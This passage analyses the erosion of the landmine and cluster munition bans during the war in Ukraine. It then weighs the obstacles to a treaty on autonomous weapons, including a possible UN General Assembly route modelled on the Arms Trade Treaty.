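The norm against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions was weaker in a major war. Russia has used both extensively in Ukraine, and the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Recorded casualties had risen to more than 5,700 by 2023.

Lithuania withdrew from the cluster munition treaty in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then left the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. A working paper for the 2026 review of the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) says the treaty has strengthened the global norm, but acknowledges that countries are joining more slowly and that cluster munitions are still being used, transferred and produced.

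A treaty on autonomous weapons would start with larger disadvantages than the two earlier bans did. Britain, France and Germany joined both bans, which brought in important armies and put pressure on their allies, but in 2026 all three preferred a non-binding text on autonomous weapons. Armies had used landmines for decades and could judge what they would lose by giving them up, whereas they expect autonomous weapons to become more valuable. Outsiders can also recognise a landmine easily but may be unable to tell whether a drone attacked on its own.

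The General Assembly offers another route, which Stop Killer Robots (2026) had identified before the conference. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, at a UN conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. If the CCW experts produce a good draft by 2028 and one state blocks it, supporters could also take it to the General Assembly, but they could not make the objecting state join the resulting treaty. No nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear weapons ban that 122 states adopted at the UN in 2017.

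Without the United States, Russia and China, such a treaty would not limit the competition between them. It could still affect them indirectly if allied armies, arms buyers and manufacturers followed its rules. Even the countries closest to Russia might join, although some of them have just given up a ban on a much older weapon. The *Guardian* found that Ukraine, which depends on drones more than any of them, was among the states that supported a protocol or were willing to consider one.
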